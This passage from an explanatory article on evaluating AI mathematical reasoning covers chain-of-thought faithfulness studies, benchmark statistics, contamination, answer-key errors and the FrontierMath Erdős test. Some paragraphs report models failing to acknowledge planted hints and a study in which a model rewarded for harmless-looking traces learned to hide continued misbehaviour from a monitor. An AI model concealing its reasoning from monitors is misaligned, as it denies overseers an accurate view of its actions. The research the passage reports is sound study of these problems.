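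But the change might also damage the model's ability to factor other quadratics or do algebra in general. A researcher would have to test the changed model on unrelated problems before attributing a different answer to the loss of S2. If the answer stayed the same, the model might have switched to another method.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure a step's importance without changing the model or the text. They have the model continue a solution 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it, then compare how often each set reaches the model's original answer. The difference is the step's advantage. This method resembles labeling steps by continuation, but is meant to find influential steps rather than valid ones.

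Two sentences from one geometry solution show why this is useful. In the first, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and in the second, that it might have misplaced point A. The sentences read alike, but only the second changed the chance of reaching the final answer. It exposed a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

The researchers tested small Qwen3 models on six collections of mathematics problems. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it changed the chance of reaching the answer by more than 10 percentage points. When the smallest model worked without a reasoning trace, only about 2% of its steps were consequential. Solutions to hard AIME problems almost always contained at least one such step, while solutions to easier problems did so less often.

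The other 98% of steps may still have mattered. Du and colleagues point out that a logically necessary step has no advantage if the model would almost always have written something equivalent anyway. A competent model nearly always squares both sides of √(x + 3) = x − 3, so S1 would score close to zero even though every later step depends on it.

Judge models were poor at spotting consequential steps from the text, even after training for the task. Of the steps that the better trained judges ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential in solutions with wrong answers, but only 8% to 16% were in solutions with right answers. Measurement noise explains little of this shortfall, since a ranking based on half of the reruns would have reached about 72%. A reader trying to pick out the decisive step in a correct solution may do no better.

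### What traces are good for

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's answer, because an explanation's steps must affect the answer and include every important cause. They doubt that current models can meet this standard reliably, since a transformer does many computations in parallel and often has several routes to the same result, while a written solution describes one route at a time. Models also leave out outside influences. In a hint test by Chen and colleagues that they cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

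They also worry about how researchers use these texts. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chains of thought and found that 21.7% relied on the chain of thought as an account of the model's computation.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* takes a more favourable view. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, treats the trace as a scratchpad. A model can leave out reasoning it can do without writing it down, but it has to use the scratchpad for anything more complicated. To test this, METR took mathematics problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts and gave the model a clue to the answer with each one. If the model then got the answer right, it had almost certainly used the clue.

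Earlier experiments used clues that simply stated the answer. METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one, an email contained a puzzle about a donkey that eats 3 inches of a piece of pasta and leaves 8. A second email said to add 4 to the solution, so the answer was 3 + 8 + 4 = 15. METR asked each model to solve the clues without written reasoning, to find out which ones required it.

In 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning to use, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its reasoning about the clue nor mentioned using it. The models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B, did not always admit that the answer came from a clue, but they almost always wrote out their reasoning about it. Another model, o3, read the traces without seeing the clues and detected 99.3% of the cases in which a model had used one. It did nearly as well when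 the clue was trivial.

The arithmetic evidence supports both positions because they concern steps of different sizes. Claude 3.5 Haiku could add 36 and 59 without writing anything, so its later explanation did not have to match how it got the answer. It could not compute cos(23423), with or without written steps, and invented a value. The donkey puzzle falls between these cases because the model could solve it, but only by writing. A trace is most likely to be informative about steps of that kind.

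The results on hard and easy questions in *Reasoning Theater* fit this account. One result from *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* seems to contradict it, since the text and the internal signal tended to agree less on tasks where writing steps helped more (a correlation of −0.42). But this correlation depends on a single planning test, and without that test it is +0.09.

METR's detection rate may not carry over to ordinary problems. When a model uses a clue to answer a problem it cannot solve, its written work is missing the solution, and o3 could look for that omission. But if a user suggested 6 as the answer to √(x + 3) = x − 3, a model could take the suggestion and still write a complete solution. METR also used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and this prompt may have made them mention the clues more often.

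False alarms would also be a problem. The detector wrongly flagged 3.8% of the solutions written without a clue. If only 100 of 10,000 solutions relied on a clue, it would flag about 99 of those and 376 of the others, so only about one flag in five would be correct.

Training could also make traces less informative. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which developers rewarded a model for traces that looked harmless to a monitor. The model learned to write such traces but kept misbehaving. METR's results come from models that did not hide their reasoning, even with modest prompting to do so.

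The two sides disagree less about practice than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues would keep using traces for communication and monitoring, but want separate tests before treating them as explanations. METR also warns against taking traces at face value, but its evidence comes from full traces, which users of leading commercial models rarely see.

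## Measuring accuracy over many problems

The checks so far apply to one solution at a time. Anyone choosing between models also needs to know how often each is right over many problems. To measure this, a test designer has to decide which problems to use, what counts as correct, how many attempts and how much computation to allow each model, and what to report. Any of these choices can change a model's score by more than the gap between two competing models.

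### How many problems a test needs

A test can't distinguish two models if both solve every problem or both solve none. It also needs enough problems. Suppose a test has n problems drawn at random from a large supply, and a model can solve a share p of that supply. With one attempt at each problem, the standard error of the model's score, which is its typical distance from p, is √(p(1 − p)/n).

If a model's true success rate is 80%, its score on 30 problems has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/30) = 0.073, or about 7 points. Roughly 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of the true rate, here between 65% and 95%. Many published comparisons use tests of this size, such as the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has only 30 problems a year. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take 400 problems.

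Two models are easier to compare when they attempt the same problems, because only the problems on which their results differ matter. Suppose one model solves 24 of 30 problems and another solves 27. If the second solved four that the first missed, and missed one that the first solved, its 10-point lead depends on those five problems. If the models were equally good, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 4 to 1, in either direction, would be 12/32, or 37.5%. The lead is therefore weak evidence that the second model is better.

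### Problems the model may have seen

Contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data, can raise a score without any gain in ability. One way to detect it is to test the model on new problems of the same kind and difficulty. In 2024, researchers did this for GSM8K with a set of about 1,000 new school problems called GSM1k. Some models scored noticeably lower on the new problems, but the strongest models of the time scored about the same on both sets.

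Annual contests supply fresh problems without extra work. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, compared small downloadable models on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. One training method, LIMR, raised a model's score on the 2024 problems from 20.7% to 30.7%, but on the 2025 problems the trained model scored 7.8% and the original 8.7%. Both scores may have been lower in 2025 because the problems were harder, but the fact that the gain disappeared suggests that the training had fitted the 2024 test too closely. This can happen even if no test problems leak into the training data, when developers try many versions of a method and keep the one that does best on a particular test.

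Another approach is to reword a problem without changing the mathematics. The running example could become "Which number is 3 more than the square root of the sum of itself and 3?" A model that had memorised the equation might fail on this version. But a model might also fail because the sentence is harder to read, and a model that had memorised the solution might still answer correctly.

A designer can also change the numbers. GSM-Symbolic, another test from 2024, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled them with new names and values. Scores varied from one version to the next and usually fell when the numbers changed. They fell much further when the researchers added a sentence that did not affect the answer.

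*VAR-MATH* (2025) applies the idea to contest problems. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, 24 could become templates, and these produced 126 variants. The test is less precise than one with 126 separate problems, because a model that can solve one variant can often solve the others. If results on variants of the same template have a correlation of 0.5, the 126 variants give about as much precision as 40 independent problems, by the formula given earlier for correlated attempts.

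The running example's twin, √(x + 3) = 3 − x, exposes the false rule in S4, which new numbers alone would not do. A designer can build other pairs by listing shortcuts that give the right answer and, for each one, writing a variant on which it fails. A model that used the larger-root rule on 50 pairs like the running example and its twin would get half the equations right, but it would score zero if the test gave credit only for solving both equations in a pair.

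Leading models now do well on new problems. One earned full marks at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and another system solved nine of First Proof's ten unpublished research problems in October. Contamination cannot be the main reason for these results, but it can still determine which of two similar models scores higher on an old public test.

### Errors in the answer key

A test also needs correct reference answers, which are hard to guarantee when the problems are difficult. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a collection of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and software checks the result. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research level.

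In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Since 338 problems remain, the final figure was 147 of the original 350, or 42%.

Errors in the answer key can rank a weaker model above a better one. Suppose 10 of 100 reference answers are wrong. A perfect model scores 90, because the grader rejects its correct answers to those 10 problems. A weaker model that solves 88 of the other 90 problems and gives the key's wrong answer to 4 of the 10 scores 92. It might match those wrong answers because it makes the same mistakes as the person who wrote the key, or because it has memorised the key. A score higher than the share of correct reference answers is therefore a warning sign of shared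 mistakes or memorisation.

These errors are common in other collections too. A team that cleaned up Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, edited 647 of them, or 14.6%. The team also found that the ranking of the tested models changed when a different judge model compared their answers with the key.

Strong models can help find errors in the answer key. A problem is worth rechecking if several of them give the same answer and it differs from the key. The reviewers should also check a random sample of the other problems. If they check only the problems on which a favoured model was marked wrong, they will correct the errors that lowered its score and leave those that raised it.

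### Giving credit for the steps

Process-aware tests grade the steps as well as the answer. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents one such test, ReasoningMath-Plus. Each of its 150 problems comes with a short list of claims that a solution must establish, and a judge model, Gemini 3 Pro, checks each step against the list. The process score is the share of valid steps, scaled from 0 to 10, with deductions for an early first error and for using more or fewer steps than the list has. A combined score weights the process at 0.7 and the answer at 0.3.

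The solution in the running example would get 10 for its answer. Three of its four steps are valid, so its process score would be at most 7.5. Its combined score would be at most 0.7 × 7.5 + 0.3 × 10 = 8.25, so the false step could lower the score by as little as 1.75 points.

The best of 14 models scored 5.8 for answers. The highest combined score was 5.14, and the average was 4.36. The fairest comparison is between the two best scores, which are less than a point apart. Part of that gap may come from the marking, because the judge's marks had a correlation of only 0.64 with human annotators' marks, and the deduction for length can penalise a valid solution that includes an extra check.

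### Several attempts and three ways to score them

A model can give different answers to the same problem, so most designers allow several attempts. They can report the average accuracy over all attempts, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, or the share for which the most common answer is correct. The table shows all three measures for an invented model that attempts five problems five times each.

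| Problem | Right answer | The five attempts | Attempts right | At least one right | Most common answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| √(x + 3) = x − 3 | 6 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 of 5 | Yes | Yes |
| √(x + 3) = 3 − x | 1 | 6, 1, 6, 6, 1 | 2 of 5 | Yes | No |
| Problem C | 12 | 12, 7, 12, 9, 12 | 3 of 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Problem D | 40 | 35, 40, 41, 40, 38 | 2 of 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Problem E | 9 | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 0 of 5 | No | No |
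| **Score** | | | **48%** | **80%** | **60%** |

The average, 12 right attempts out of 25, is the accuracy a user can expect from asking once. The majority score is relevant to a user who can ask five times and take a vote. The 80% is relevant only if something can pick out the right attempt, as Lean can for a formal proof. A student who has five different answers and no way to check them doesn't benefit from one of them being right.

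Researchers use pass@k for the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, and pass@1 for the average success rate. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them succeed, a random choice of k of those attempts contains at least one success with probability 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For the twin, with n = 5, c = 2 and k = 2, there are 10 possible pairs of attempts, and 3 of them contain no success, so the probability is 0.7. Averaged over the five problems in the table, pass@2 is 66%.

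Guessing inflates pass@k. A model that picks at random among four options has a 90% chance (1 − 0.75⁸) of being right at least once in eight attempts. Pass@k can also be noisy. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) reports 128 attempts by one model at each AIME 2024 problem, split into 16 groups of eight. The average score was 27.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points between groups. Pass@8 was 56.5%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes a Bayesian framework as an alternative. In a simple version, a model that fails all eight attempts gets an estimated success rate of 1/10 instead of 0, because eight failures don't show that success is impossible.

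Average accuracy and pass@10 can also rise by very different amounts after the same training. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared two models with the models they were trained from. On AIME 2024, DeepScaleR's average rose by 9.0 points but its pass@10 by only 0.2, so it mostly became more reliable on problems that the original model could already solve occasionally. For S1.1-7B, the average rose by 5.7 points and pass@10 by 13.5, which suggests that it could now solve problems that the original model could not.

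A model can solve different problems on each attempt. GPT-5 Pro, a model from 2025, solved six of 48 Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. It solved four problems in both runs and eight in total, so it scored 13% each time and 17% by pass@2. The runs used different software, which may account for some of the difference.

### How settings move a score

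Hochlehnert and colleagues also tested nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters to measure how much a score depends on settings unrelated to the model's ability, such as the seed, temperature and top-p. The seed is the number that starts the random choice of tokens, so a new seed gives a new run. Temperature controls how random the choice is, and top-p is a cutoff that excludes unlikely tokens.

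| What the researchers changed | Largest reported change in score |
|---|---|
| Seed | 15 points |
| Temperature | 15 points |
| Top-p | 8 points |
| Computer cluster | 8 points |
| Testing software | 4.5 points |

The figure for testing software comes from a comparison of two models, one of which scored 26.6% with both programs. Scores also fell when the researchers left out the format a model had learned in training, or shortened the maximum output, which cut off some solutions before the answer. Large commercial models may be less sensitive to these settings, but each problem in a small test still counts for a large share of their score.

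Some published gains disappeared when models were tested under the same conditions. The OpenRS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. When Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten runs on AIME 2024, one of these models scored 28.9%, compared with 28.7% for its starting model. DeepScaleR did improve on the same starting model, scoring 37.0% on AIME 2024 and 30.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 28.7% and 22.3%.

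They recommend at least ten runs on small tests. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes 50 runs on AIME 2025. Repeated runs remove only part of the uncertainty, though. If pᵢ is the chance that the model solves problem i, the variance between runs on the same n problems is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), divided by n². The rest of the variance p(1 − p)/n comes from the choice of problems, so rerunning the test does not reduce it.

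The starting model scored 28.7%, for which the standard error formula gives 8.3 points on 30 problems. Its scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, which leaves √(8.3² − 4.8²), or about 6.8 points, for the choice of problems. Averaging ten runs reduces the error from variation between runs to 1.5 points, but the total error is still about 6.9 points. Ten runs therefore give a good estimate of how the model does on AIME 2024 and a much rougher one of how it would do on similar problems.

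When researchers test a training method, results also vary because training the same model twice gives different results. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) reports five training runs for each of several methods. The new method raised the average over all the tests from 36.1% to 37.3%, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p ≈ 0.008). On two small contest sets, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, the variation between runs was about as large as the gains.

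### Budgets and what to report

A model usually solves more problems if it can write more, use more tools or try more approaches, so its score is hard to interpret without knowing what budget it had. FrontierMath allows each model 1,000,000 tokens per problem and forces it to submit an answer if it reaches 660,000. A wrong answer and a missing one both score zero, so a model loses nothing by guessing. First Proof removes this incentive to guess by using negative marks.

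A designer can set the limit in tokens or in money. An equal token limit does not account for price, and one model may cost ten times as much per token as another. An equal dollar limit reflects what a buyer gets for the same money, but it makes the score depend on prices that can change suddenly.

A useful report gives the number of problems, the version of the test, the number of attempts, the measure, the standard error, the settings and the budget. The version matters because one name can refer to different sets of problems. AMC 2023, for example, has 40 problems in the tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues but 83 in *Stepwise Think-Critique*. A report can state the settings briefly. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), which describes a set of unsolved problems, states that models get four runs per problem, an output budget of one million tokens per run, and tools for running Python,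 issuing commands and searching the web.

### Which tests are used up

Tests now quickly become too easy for AI systems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which introduces a set of unsolved problems, recounts that high school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, and that by the end of 2025 AI systems were solving problems meant for only the best human experts. The best score on FrontierMath's Tier 4 rose from low double figures to nearly perfect in about a year. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the corrected version. AI systems had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once by September 12, 2026, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

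OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to some of the problems and solutions. When Epoch AI tested GPT-5 Pro, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems and Epoch AI held back the other 20. This access could have helped OpenAI's models, but it can't explain solutions to problems that the company had never seen.

| Test | What a model has to produce | Best result | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
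| International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2026 | Six full proofs | 42 of 42 | None |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Answers to research-level problems | 98% | Almost none |
| First Proof, October 2026 | Ten full proofs | 9 of 10 | Little, but each batch has new problems |
| ReasoningMath-Plus | Answers with steps | 5.14 of 10 (combined score) | Considerable for the models tested, which are no longer the latest |
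| FrontierMath Erdős, at launch | Lean proofs for open problems | 3% | Most of the test |

A test that has become too easy for the best models can still be useful for smaller ones. Researchers who train models small enough to run on one graphics card still use AIME because those models fail most of its problems.

### Announced successes and missing failures

Once models can solve almost every problem with a known answer, the natural next step is to test them on unsolved problems. AI companies have announced many solutions to such problems, but a list of successes does not measure accuracy. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom name five weaknesses in this kind of evidence, four of them taken from a 2026 lecture by Terence Tao.

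The most serious difficulty is reporting bias, because companies announce successes but not failures. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of solving any given open problem. If its developers try 500 problems, they can expect five solutions and have over a 99% chance of at least one. Readers who see only the five announcements can't tell this system from one that solved five problems out of five.

The success rate in OpenAI's October release depends heavily on whether all attempted problems are counted. OpenAI published statistics on the problems it had attempted, and Leech and colleagues put the total at about 4,000. Of these, 372 (about 9%) have results. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372, or roughly 6% of all the problems it attempted. An earlier announcement had given a success rate of 45%.

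Undisclosed running times are another weakness. Even a published time can mislead if it covers only successful attempts. Those behind the October release took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro each. If the failed attempts took as long, the total was about 32 hours per result.

Human help is also hard to assess. A mathematician who suggests a promising approach may have done the most difficult part, and companies seldom publish the prompts. Contamination is a matter of degree when the problem is open. A model may copy a forgotten solution from an old paper, or it may combine known techniques in a new way, as mathematicians often do. Different companies try different problems, so their announcements don't show which model is better or when models could first solve a particular problem.

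### FrontierMath Erdős

Adamczewski and Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős to avoid these weaknesses. Bloom runs a website that lists 1,217 problems posed by Paul Erdős, of which 652 were still open in August 2026. Many are obscure, so Bloom chose the ones that seemed most interesting and difficult. A human solution to any of the chosen problems would have merited a paper in a high-level journal. The test has 68 conjectures, each of which a model must prove or disprove in Lean.

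A public library already had Lean statements for 50 of the conjectures. AI formalised the other 18 and Bloom reviewed them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns that some of these statements may still contain errors.

Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It works without human help or internet access, but can use Lean, other mathematical software and the text of 476,000 papers dated up to 2022. Comparator then checks that a submitted proof establishes the exact statement. Because the list of problems is fixed, every failure counts toward the model's score.

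At the launch on September 1, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 solved none. Astra's solutions cost $218 and $247 and took 15 and 16 hours. From a cost of $300 per attempt and a success rate of 3%, Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that each solution costs roughly $10,000, including failed attempts.

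Two solutions are weak evidence for ranking models. The standard error of Astra's score is about 2 points, and a model with a true success rate of 3% would score zero about one time in eight (0.97⁶⁸ ≈ 0.13). Repeated attempts provide better evidence. Epoch AI ran Astra again on most of the problems, often with a larger budget, and Astra solved five at least once.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
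|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, so its two successes in the official run were not luck. The five problems it solved amount to 7% of the test, but this figure can't be compared with the official 3% because it counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, and budgets varied. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per problem solved. That total includes 172 attempts at 56 other problems, none of which it solved.

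Astra disproved problem 1, but Adamczewski and Bloom excluded the result from the official score because its true cost, $405, exceeded the limit. Astra's prices were not yet public, so the software that tracked its spending used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. This gave Astra almost twice the intended budget. Excluding the result doesn't fully correct the error, because Astra paced its work according to the wrong figures.

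In the set {3, 5, 6, 7}, every selection of numbers has a different sum. Erdős asked in 1931 how small the largest member of such a set can be, and conjectured that for n numbers it is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. In this example, 2ⁿ is 16, so the largest member is 7/16 of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that for any positive fraction, however small, some set has a largest member below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

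The scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model has to formalise its proof as well as find it. OpenAI's proof about another Erdős problem, on distances between points in the plane, took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on. A model could find an argument like that but run out of money before finishing the Lean translation. The problems also reflect the tastes of Erdős and Bloom. Seven concern Sidon sets, in which all sums of two members are different, so a single new idea might solve several of them.

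By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). This count includes the five that Astra solved for Epoch AI and many from OpenAI's October release. It combines different systems, budgets and numbers of attempts, so it is not a score for any one model.

These solutions will eventually enter training data. No model Epoch AI had tested by that date had a published training cutoff later than June 2026, when none of the solutions existed yet. For later models, Epoch AI can leave out every problem solved before the cutoff and compare all models on the rest. A model trained after October 29 would be tested on at most 51 problems, all still unsolved then. Astra's launch score would fall from 3% to zero on those problems.
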